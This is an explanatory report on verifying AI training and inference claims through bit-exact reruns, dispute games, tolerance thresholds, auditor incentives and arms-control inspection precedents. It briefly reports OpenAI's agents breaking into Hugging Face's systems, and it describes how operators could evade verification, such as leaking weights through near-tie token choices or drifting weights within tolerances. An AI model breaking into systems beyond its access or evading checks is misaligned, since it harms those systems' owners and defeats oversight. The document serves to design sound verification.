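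Even on one type of chip, the split can change with the batch size, which for a chatbot is the number of requests the server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one chip and got identical bits every time. But in an experiment cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different replies when it received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server may group a request with a different number of other customers' requests each time, which changes how it splits the sums. Servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPUs have the same problem, according to a passage Willison (2025)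 quotes from Thinking Machines Lab.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the reply to one customer can also depend on what other customers asked. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and if one of these is full, the token may have to go elsewhere. In training, the chips add up their adjustments to the weights over the network, and the communication software may combine them in a different order from one run to the next.

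### How one bit becomes a false dispute

Suppose an honest developer trains a model on one type of chip and an honest challenger reruns the training on another. If one multiplication in step 1 differs by a single bit, the hashes of every later checkpoint differ too. The dispute game then narrows the disagreement to that multiplication, which the referee repeats on its own chip. If the referee's chip is the same type as the challenger's, the developer loses. If it is a third type, the referee may find both wrong.

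Rounding differences can also protect a cheat. The game looks for the first step at which the records diverge. Rounding now makes them diverge at step 1, so the referee never gets to step 437,512, where the developer in the earlier example trained on forbidden papers. Verifiers therefore need bitwise reproducibility to catch cheats and to clear honest developers.

### Fixing the order

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues wrote for Verde, makes every chip add in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, a chip may still compute many output numbers at once, but for each one it has to add the products one after another, from first to last. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines. It slows chips down because it prevents some of the parallel work that makes them fast.

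| Model | Nvidia chip | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

RepOps slows a single multiplication less as the matrices grow, which is encouraging for frontier models. But the developer would have to use RepOps in the original run, or the challenger's result would not match. If RepOps had added 67% to the training time, Meta's ten-week run would have taken almost 17 weeks.

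The real penalty would probably be much larger, because Arun and colleagues measured it against ordinary FP32 training. Frontier developers mostly train with 16-bit numbers, which are faster. An H100, the chip Meta used, can perform at most about 67 trillion ordinary FP32 operations a second, about a sixth of the 400 trillion that Meta sustained per chip with 16-bit numbers. Extending RepOps to 16-bit numbers is difficult because fewer chips follow the common rounding standard, IEEE 754, at that precision. RepOps also works on only one chip at a time so far.

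Reproducing a run on identical chips takes much less extra time. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips, using ordinary training software set to add numbers in a fixed order. Fixing the order made each step take 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

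Their measurements leave out tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the work of each layer and add up their partial results. For messages above 128 megabytes, the fast way of adding them inside a machine was not reproducible. The two reproducible settings lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better setting could add 6–10% to the time for a step, though they think the effect may be small in practice because chips can compute while they communicate. They propose a custom routine that would avoid the loss, but they have not built it. The low overhead on eight chips has also not been shown to hold on 16,384.

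For inference, Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that split each sum the same way whatever the batch size, and LMSYS built on them in SGLang, a program for serving models. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum, one test took 42 seconds with these routines instead of 26, or 62% longer. A company whose traffic all slowed by this much would need roughly 62% more chips to serve the same customers.

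### Recording what a rerun needs

The developer could instead let its chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest and record what the verifier needs to reproduce that order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* does this by including the batch size in the claim, so that a verifier with the same type of chip and software can rebuild a batch of the same shape. For a dense model, the verifier could probably use dummy text in place of the other customers' requests. For a mixture-of-experts model, it may need the real requests, so checking one reply could expose several customers' data to the machines doing the rerun.

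Srivastava and colleagues use a log to get exact agreement between different types of chip. The developer and the auditor both calculate in a 64-bit format and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between their results because they are only in the last digits. Rounding doesn't remove a difference when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

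With this method, every pairing of the three types of chip tested gave identical models. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay in the last digits, and that calculating at higher precision gives up the savings from 16-bit training.

The size of the log is the bigger problem. For a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the log took up about 20 megabytes per training step, with an entry for each of about 92 million numbers. The auditor needed only about 21 of those entries, but nobody could tell in advance which ones. If Meta had logged just one entry for every number that passed from one layer of its model to the next, it would have logged about two million entries per token (126 layers times 16,384 numbers per layer). At five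 entries per byte, the log for 15.6 trillion tokens would have filled 6.4 million terabytes, 27 times what Meta's storage system could hold.

A log also gives a dishonest developer some freedom, because the auditor copies the developer's choices from it. If 20 results in a step are close enough to a boundary, the developer can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) versions of that step. All of them come from the declared program and data, so Srivastava and colleagues think the developer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way. They leave open what else the developer could achieve.

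### Accepting small differences

If exact agreement costs too much, the verifier can accept results that are close enough. Karvonen and colleagues do this for language models. To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate a score, and a common serving method adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the verifier uses the same seed as the provider, it adds the same random numbers. It can then measure how far the provider's choice falls short:

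shortfall = highest total − total for the provider's token

Suppose the verifier's highest total is 7.31. Rounding could plausibly explain why the provider chose a token with a total of 7.30, but a choice with a total of 4.10 is hard to explain. The verifier averages the shortfall from the highest total over many tokens and compares it with the average from honest runs. It can check a whole reply in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it.

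In honest reruns, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a provider secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each, 300 tokens were almost always enough to detect it. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. But when Karvonen and colleagues accepted honest results from both A100 and H200 chips for one mixture-of-experts model, their standard score could no longer detect a slight increase in the randomness of its replies. The score detected the increase again when the provider and verifier used the same setup, and other ways of combining the scores also helped.

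These results are for a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the verifier in the previous section, who made 3,000 checks a day, would get 30 false alarms daily, so an agreement would need a stricter threshold or a second, exact rerun of anything suspicious.

A tolerance also leaves room for cheating. An average over thousands of tokens can hide one altered reply. An operator could also use near-ties between tokens to smuggle out data. Suppose the operator could choose freely between two words at 2% of tokens, encoding one bit with each choice. A fleet sending 17 billion replies a day, each 500 tokens long, could then leak 21 gigabytes a day, enough to leak the 810 gigabytes of weights in Meta's model in 38 days. This is a rough upper limit, since using every near-tie would probably raise the number of mismatches. Exact comparison would close this channel.

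*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds a tolerance into the dispute game. The challenger looks for the first part of the computation where its results differ from the prover's by more than an agreed threshold, and the parties narrow the dispute from there to one operator. The last step can use either of two limits.

One is a mathematical limit on rounding error. Each FP32 addition can be off by a fraction of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a sum of n numbers x₁ to xₙ, the errors add up to at most about

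(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

For the sum of 16,384 products in the earlier example, this limit allows an error of about 0.1% of the products' combined size. Individual errors tend to cancel, so a statistical version of the limit grows only with the square root of n and allows about 0.003%. Yao and colleagues based the other limit on measurements. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia chip, recorded the largest differences for each operator and tripled them. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the mathematical limits.

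The team then attacked its own system by slightly altering the results of many operators, each within its limit, to try to change the model's final answer. Under the worst-case limit, up to 12.6% of the attacks on a language model with 8 billion parameters succeeded, as did up to 58.6% of those on an older, smaller model. The statistical version of the limit reduced these figures to 2.4% and zero. No attack succeeded under the measured limits, and 1,000 honest runs per model caused no false alarms. But that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean nine false alarms a day for the verifier who makes 3,000 checks a day.

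The measured limits also weaken the guarantee that makes dispute games attractive, which is that only one party has to be honest. A committee applies the limits by rerunning the disputed operator and voting, so most of its members have to be honest.

Tolerances are riskier for training than for inference because each training step starts from the result of the one before. A developer could stay within the limit at every step and still push the weights slightly in the same direction a million times. Yao and colleagues suggest looking for the first training step that exceeds the tolerance, but here no step would exceed it. Their measurements, which cover only inference, show that honest rounding errors do not build up from one layer of a model to the next, but this is little evidence about the effect of deliberate errors over a long training run. For training, requiring exact results seems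 better than allowing a tolerance, even with an overhead of a few percent, provided the verifier can get the right chips.

### An American run on Chinese chips

Rival states may not want to use each other's chips. All the AI chips in the experiments above came from Nvidia, so the experiments don't show how closely a run on Nvidia chips would match a rerun on, say, Huawei's. In a demonstration by Arun and colleagues, however, RepOps gave the same results on an ordinary processor as on an AI chip, which suggests that a fixed order of operations can work across very different designs.

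If China wanted to repeat an American training run on Huawei chips, those chips would have to round every operation exactly as the original chips did. That is plausible in FP32 if both follow the standard. The fast 16-bit circuits are harder to match because they add several products at a time, and manufacturers can round differently inside them. The American developer would have to avoid any operation that the Chinese chips couldn't match, which could slow the original run by much more than 8%.

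A tolerance would avoid this, but the two sides would first have to agree on how much honest runs differ between the two makes of chip. If mixing two generations of Nvidia chips was enough to hide a small change, mixing two manufacturers' chips would probably hide more. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate the differences, because a looser tolerance would make its own cheating easier.

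The referee has an easier job than the challenger because it may only have to check a single sum. Any computer can imitate another chip's arithmetic exactly if it has the rules, though this is far too slow for a whole training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to check 16-bit multiplications and additions this way, by breaking them down into operations on whole numbers. A Chinese laboratory could therefore settle a dispute about one operator on its own processors, as long as Nvidia disclosed how its circuits round or somebody worked it out by testing them.

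The most practical solution is probably to rerun each side's work on the same type of chip that did it originally. China would use Nvidia chips to check American runs, and the United States would use Huawei chips to check Chinese ones. Each side would worry that the other's chips might be rigged. To check, it could emulate a random sample of the operators on its own processors and compare the results. A few hundred such checks would probably expose a chip that falsified 1% of its operators, but not one that gave false results only when it received a rare signal.

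### Freezing the software

Exact reruns also need the same software. Yao and colleagues object that forcing a fixed order of additions means giving up the chip makers' mature libraries and redesigning how chips divide up sums. Engineers also update these libraries often to gain speed, and a treaty that stopped the updates would make computing more expensive for every AI company. Some libraries, such as Nvidia's cuDNN, are closed-source, so a rival cannot inspect how they order their additions.

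A developer could keep updating its software under an agreement if it recorded which version it used for each job and kept a copy. A company that changed its software every week would have 52 versions a year to archive, which would take little storage compared with its traffic. A verifier can also run a closed library without reading its code, although a rival state may hesitate to trust code that it can't inspect. Reproducibility doesn't always require new libraries, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues got their results on eight chips mainly by choosing settings in existing ones.

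Even with a tolerance, new chips or library versions can push honest results outside the agreed thresholds, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The parties would then have to repeat their measurements and approve new limits. Under exact comparison, they would only have to store the new version.

Hardware is harder to archive than software. A verifier in 2031 could do little with a copy of the software from 2026 unless it also had working chips of the right type. Verifiers would have to either make their challenges while the original type of chip was still in service or set aside enough old machines to rerun the samples later.

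## Who would rerun the work, and why they would be honest

Even perfect reproducibility doesn't help verify a claim unless someone reruns the work. Verde's guarantee needs only one honest party, which is the developer if its claim is true. If the claim is false, someone else must have the recorded inputs, enough machines of the right type, and a reason to do the work and report the true result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that a refereed dispute needs a second computation to compare with the first, whereas a cryptographic proof would let one person verify a result alone.

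### Rival states

Because they are rivals, the United States and China would each want to know whether the other was cheating, and neither would need a reward for finding out. But a rival lacks the inputs needed to rerun the work. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the verifier holds only hashes. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures AI code and weights will be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A rival would therefore have to rerun the work on its own computers inside the other side's building, if the agreement gave it the right to demand that.

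A rival may also have reasons to accuse falsely, since a long dispute could tie up the other side's chips or provide an excuse for leaving the agreement. The dispute game protects an honest prover against false accusations because the accuser must submit its own complete record. In the addition example, suppose the prover truthfully reports 31 and a malicious challenger insists on 41. The challenger's record must contain an error, and the game leads the referee to the step where it claims that 14 plus 9 is 33. Ten states that all insisted on 41 would lose in the same way, but they could convict the prover if a committee decided the matter by vote.

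Answering an accusation takes a lot of computing, however. In the earlier example of a run of a million steps, the prover had to rerun about 1% of its training, which took 17 hours on 16,384 chips. The accuser can invent its hashes with almost no computing. A hundred false accusations, each about a different part of the run, would force the prover to use as much computing as the original training took. An agreement could limit this by giving each state a yearly quota of challenges and reducing the quota whenever the state lost a challenge.

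A sampled audit gives the accuser an easier option, because its computer in the sealed room can falsely report a mismatch. Under the overview's rules, the machines then release no result and an investigation follows, so one rigged computer can block a verdict but can't produce a guilty one. The overview proposes that both sides agree on a permitted rate of such faults and treat any higher rate as suspicious. A dispute game could then force the accuser to show where its calculation differs.

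No game can refute the accusation that a state has a secret data centre, because there is no record to argue about. Reciprocity may discourage some false accusations. Harack and colleagues note that some agreements make each state both prover and verifier, so a state that accuses falsely can expect to be falsely accused in return.

### Auditors

A company's auditor would get the inputs under contract, but it is less clear whether it would have the machines to rerun the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, has between 21 and 50 staff. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

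An auditor can use a smaller cluster than the developer's. With 1% as many chips, it can rerun 1% of the work in the time the developer takes to do all of it. For Meta's run, that would take 164 chips for ten weeks and cost about $550,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Rerunning all of the training would cost about $55 million, more than half of the UK institute's annual budget.

Auditors could also rent secure machines for their reruns, as clients do in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. But some companies that rent out AI chips, such as Google, also train frontier models, so an auditor might rent from the company it was auditing.

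Lack of access can limit an outside investigation more than lack of money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The paper's experiments suggest that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access to a model with more data or computing. But neither can replace the model's weights, which auditors need to reproduce its output in an exact rerun.

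The auditor also needs a reason to report bad news. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for such contracts may end up approving companies without real scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't fully solve this, because the auditor may still fear losing future work or access.

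A common benchmark in other industries is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that served only the accord's six companies and earned the same amount from each would get 16.7% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few clients. They suggest exploring other sources of funding, such as insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but say there is too little evidence to recommend one. Insurers look promising because they lose money when an auditor misses a real danger.

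Reruns are easier to check than other kinds of audit. An auditor who judges a company's safety culture can be generous without anybody noticing, but a second auditor can repeat a rerun and compare hashes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body use this kind of repetition to inspect auditors.

### Companies that check each other

Competing AI companies already have the chips and experts to rerun the work, and each would benefit if a rival had to stop cheating. But they also have reasons to keep quiet about cheating they find. A scandal at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them, and the exposed company could retaliate when its turn came to check. A handful of firms that check each other every year could easily become lenient with each other. Checking would also give each company's closest competitors access to its training code, so the companies would probably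 need an independent body to run the machines and report only whether a check had passed.

Competition law is another obstacle in the United States. An article in Lawfare quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause in AI development, which include each lab verifying that the others have stopped. The article warns that a detailed agreement between rivals about when to release products might violate antitrust law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September over an alleged pact to slow down. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

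Companies have little official guidance on what they may share with each other. At the end of its term, the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the two agencies asked in February 2026 for views on possible new guidance. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other even about attempts to copy their models.

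AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's reaction under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Another Lawfare article suggests a narrower option, in which Congress would protect cooperation on safety as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. The legal risk would probably be smaller if a government set the limit and an independent auditor checked it, because the companies would have less to agree on among themselves.

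### Why checkers stop checking

A checker who is paid only for finding cheating has little reason to rerun the work once cheating becomes rare. This problem, called the verifier's dilemma, is familiar from optimistic rollups, which are blockchain services that use dispute games to protect their customers' money. A rollup's operator processes transactions and posts the result, which stands unless a checker disputes it within a set period, usually seven days. Lee (2025) points out in *Looking for Attention* that a checker can stay online and appear active without rerunning anything.

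Suppose an auditor can rerun an interval of training for $500,000 and earns a $20 million bounty for proving that the developer cheated. Suppose also that the rerun always exposes cheating, which is a generous assumption.

| Chance that the developer cheated | Expected bounty | Expected profit from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 2.5% | $500,000 | $0 |
| 1% | $200,000 | –$300,000 |
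| 0.1% | $20,000 | –$480,000 |

If the chance that a check finds cheating is below 2.5%, the auditor does better not to check. The developer can work this out too, and it can cheat once it expects no check. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) analyses this as a formal game and concludes that constant honesty and constant checking can't last together. If the auditor always checks, the developer stays honest, but then the auditor is paying for searches that never find anything. In the example, raising the bounty to $50 million would lower the break-even point to 1%, but no bounty would lower it to zero.

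An auditor paid a fixed fee doesn't need to find cheating to make money. If it gets $600,000 for each rerun whatever the result, it makes a profit of $100,000 by doing the work, but $600,000 by skipping the rerun and copying the developer's hash. The auditor should therefore have to commit to its own hash before it sees the developer's.

Lee proposes a similar test for rollups. The operator posts the root of a Merkle tree, and a randomly chosen checker has to supply the two hashes directly below it within a time limit. A checker who hasn't done the computation will miss the deadline and pay a penalty. If the checker's two hashes don't produce the root when hashed together, a dispute game follows. The same test could work for Verde, whose checkpoint hashes are also Merkle roots, although a dishonest developer could give the two hashes to an auditor who hasn't rerun the work.

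Lee calculates that penalties below $1,000, with tests in fewer than 1% of periods, could keep rollup checkers attentive. AI reruns cost much more, and skipping one is unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of the rerun divided by the chance of a test. For a $500,000 rerun with a 1% chance of a test, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. If half of all reruns came with a test, it would have to exceed $1 million.

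Another remedy is to plant faults. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), a system called Truebit makes operators post wrong results from time to time so that checkers have something to find. If 5% of an auditor's assignments contained a planted fault and missing one cost it a $12 million contract, skipping a $500,000 rerun would cost it $600,000 on average. Landis warns that checkers may learn which operators plant the mistakes and check only those. In an AI agreement, the organisers would also need to commit to a sealed list of planted faults beforehand, or a developer caught cheating could claim that the fault was planted.

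States need such incentives less because their own security depends on the checks. But if an agreement had thirty members, each might leave the expensive reruns to the others. The agreement could prevent this by requiring each member in turn to rerun a fixed number of intervals and submit the hashes.

### When both sides make the same mistake

If two parties report the same false result, no dispute begins. They may have colluded, and *Proof of Diligence* (2024) notes that research on collusion in paid computing has proposed remedies but not fully solved the problem. Or they may be honest but share a fault. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of parties who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, such as those caused by renting from the same data centre.

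Two machines can fail together much more often if even a small share of their faults have a common cause. Suppose each machine gets one job in 1,000 wrong. If their faults are independent, both fail on the same job about once in a million jobs. If a tenth of the faults come from a bug that affects both machines, they fail together about once in 10,000 jobs, a hundred times as often.

Some faults shared by both sides don't help a developer cheat. If both sides' chips round a sum incorrectly, the rerun still shows that the developer ran the declared program. A bug in a safety check is more serious. If a filter for papers on engineering viruses skips very long files, both sides will run it, get identical results and report that the data is clean without having checked those files. If both sides use the same manufacturer's chips, a hidden flaw in them would be worse still, because anyone who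 knew of it could make both machines give the same false answer.

The system overview calls for the prover's, the verifier's and a third party's machines to come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible. This conflicts with the previous section, where the easiest way to get exact agreement was to use the same chips and software on both sides. A reasonable compromise would be the one suggested earlier for rival states, which uses matching chips for most reruns and a different design for spot checks. People would still have to read the filter program, since different chips would reproduce its bug.

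### Third countries

A third country could supply the third set of machines. Its involvement would also help if two rivals were both cheating and each preferred to keep quiet about the other. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published on 28 September 2026, argues for Australia. Australia has no frontier labs to favour and no frontier programme to benefit from a rival's secrets. It also has verification experience, as it hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the third most of any country.

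The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see Australia, an American ally, as neutral, and proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body. With several sets of machines, no country would have to trust Australia's machines alone. China could also nominate a country to rerun the same samples.

Australia's capacity is small so far. Its AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million for four years and no explicit mandate for verification. If it spent its whole budget renting chips at the price assumed above, it could rerun about nine of the 10,000-step intervals a year. The country has 160 data centres, but that figure doesn't show how many contain the right chips. To check both American and Chinese training exactly, Australia would probably need chips from both countries, and either supplier could cut it off. Checking inference would be a more realistic start, because a few machines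 of each type could rerun thousands of replies a day.

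## Challenge inspections in arms control as a precedent

A state that wants to rerun a rival's work needs a right to demand the records, and arms control treaties contain a similar right. In a challenge inspection, one party demands access to a site because it suspects a violation there. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a site that a state has declared, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. The random challenges to recorded AI work described earlier count as routine inspections because they are not prompted by suspicion.

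The best-known right to challenge inspections is in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and bans chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared factories. Article IX also allows any member state to request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, but no state has ever done so.

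### From the request to the report

A state that doubts another's compliance can first ask it questions, and the other state has ten days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can have a group of experts study the evidence. States should try to settle their doubts this way whenever possible, but they may request an inspection immediately.

The request names the site, the rule the state may have broken and the evidence for the suspicion. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can let the inspection proceed by abstaining.

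The OPCW must tell the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the time limits after that. The timetable below is the longest for an undeclared site, as worked out for American companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

| Hours after landing | Latest point for each step |
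|---|---|
| 12 | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the boundary that the accuser requested or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the site and start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 | The inspectors get inside |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

A state can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to five days, including the 12 hours' notice. At a declared site, the inspection has to start within 39 hours of the inspectors' landing.

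Under managed access, inspectors negotiate with the state over where they may go and what they may do once inside. The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers or limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation. Britain tested this at its own government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, according to the proceedings of an expert workshop edited by Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

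The inspectors report the facts they found and how far the inspected state cooperated. The council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay part of the cost.

### Why no state has asked

One possible explanation is that the threat of an inspection deters violations, so nobody needs to request one. In 2002 the US official John Bolton described challenge inspections as a deterrent and a way to establish facts. But if deterrence were the whole explanation, states would have few suspicions. *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (Tucker, 2007) points out that the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations without requesting an inspection of any of them.

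Tucker thinks the drawbacks of requesting a challenge inspection deter states from doing so. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify its request, and the accused can retaliate by demanding to inspect a sensitive site in the accuser's country. The council may block the request, and even a successful request can look like a confrontation, so governments often prefer to raise their concerns in private.

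The inspectors may also find nothing. Suppose a government is 80% sure that its rival is cheating, and that an inspection finds proof half the time if the rival is cheating. The inspection then has a 40% chance of finding proof and a 60% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the government should still put the chance of cheating at 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6), but the rival can now present itself as innocent.

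States have also had gentler options. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2019) describes how the OPCW treated many missing declarations and laws as implementation problems and offered help, to avoid the political hostility that an accusation would cause. This worked well for these lapses, but the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria was much harder to manage and divided the OPCW's members.

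No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drawbacks of making a request seem to explain this better than deterrence does, although nobody can count the violations that fear of inspection prevented. Tucker warns that the political hurdle rises the longer the right goes unused. The OPCW's staff still prepare for a first request, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported their readiness to the council 28 years after the convention came into force.

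### Refusals, votes and quotas in nuclear arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar tool, the special inspection, which it can request when routine inspections and a state's own explanations don't give it enough information. Because the agency makes the request, no rival state has to act as the accuser.

North Korea showed the limits of this right in 1993. It had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but traces that inspectors collected indicated several operations. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites it believed held waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council.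 In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal but did not open the two sites. Its refusal still signaled to other governments that it probably had something to hide.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, an on-site inspection needs the support of at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it. If a third of each council supported an inspection, a third opposed it and a third abstained, only the chemical inspection would take place.

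An earlier attempt to ban all nuclear tests stalled partly over the number of inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, which feared espionage. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year, then eight to ten. By early 1963 it was asking for seven and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). They never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

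Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. If one of 70 unexplained tremors in a year were a secret test, three random inspections would have a 4% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10% chance. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but seven inspections would still have left a good deal of doubt.

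### Challenging recorded work

In an AI agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for challenge inspections would have to cover undeclared data centres as well as declared work, which leaves hashes that the verifier can challenge.

| Element | Chemical convention | Declared AI work | Undeclared data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One state explains its suspicion | A random draw picks a record | One state explains its suspicion |
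| Deadline | Up to 108 hours after landing | Can be days, because the hash already fixes the record | Has to be hours, before chips or data leave |
| Access | Managed access to buildings | A rerun in a sealed room | Entry to the building and its machines |
| Sample | Five to seven chemical samples | Hundreds or thousands of records | Chips, power supply and any surviving data |
| Refusal | Goes into the inspectors' report | Counts as a failed check | Grounds for suspicion, but not proof |

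Challenge inspections are a good precedent for using dispute games to check declared work. Both start from a declaration, give the other side a right to check it and require the inspected party to produce evidence. Dispute games are also less vulnerable to delay. A factory with five days' notice can clean its equipment, but a developer that has committed to a record can't change it unnoticed, however long the verifier waits.

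A verifier of AI records could also check far more samples than inspectors can in a challenge inspection. The OPCW told the 2002 workshop that its inspectors could realistically collect and analyse at most two soil or wipe samples, three liquid samples and two waste water samples on site during a challenge inspection. The verifier in the earlier example checked 3,000 records a day. At that scale, a disagreement like the one in 1963 would matter less. If one side wanted 700 checks a day and the other offered 300, 300 checks would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 1% were false.

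Random selection also suits data better than buildings. In the workshop's fictional case, the inspected state let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by lot. If one room had contained something forbidden, they would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. Some participants thought this was a poor use of the method, which works best when the places look identical from outside and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Hashes in a log also look alike from outside, and the verifier can draw enough of them to have a good chance of finding a violation.

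Chemical inspections are also a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. The OPCW's analysis software can hide part of its results, and at the strictest setting it reports only whether a chemical from the most dangerous category is present. That resembles the pass-or-fail result from the sealed room. But the workshop noted that a chemist who sees only "yes" or "no" can't tell whether the machine works properly. An AI verifier would have the same problem, which is another reason to plant known faults among the records.

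The US Senate approved the convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample leave American territory for testing, and India adopted a similar rule. States would probably be at least as protective of their model weights, so the proposal to rerun the work inside the developer's own building would remove one likely objection.

### Making challenges routine

If a computer picks 3,000 records to challenge at random every day, the developer has no reason to take any one draw as an accusation, and no government has to reveal its intelligence to justify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some evidence that avoiding accusations makes a difference. By November 2006, 77 states had declared 5,225 general chemical plants, and the OPCW used software to help choose a small fraction of them to inspect each year. Its inspectors spent 1,272 days at such plants in 2005, while no state used its right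 to request a challenge inspection.

States can resist routine checks too. The convention requires sampling during spot checks at one class of chemical factory, but Tucker found that sampling had rarely happened. Several states claimed, with no legal basis, that it was voluntary or only for resolving anomalies. An AI agreement should therefore start reruns on the first day, before skipping them becomes normal.

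Sometimes a verifier will want to check a particular record because of a tip from a spy or a whistleblower. An agreement could let each side choose, say, 100 of the 3,000 records and mix them with the randomly selected ones. If the developer couldn't tell which were which, the verifier could follow up a suspicion without making an accusation or exposing its source. This would work only for checks that need few resources, so full disputes over training runs would still need the quota suggested earlier.

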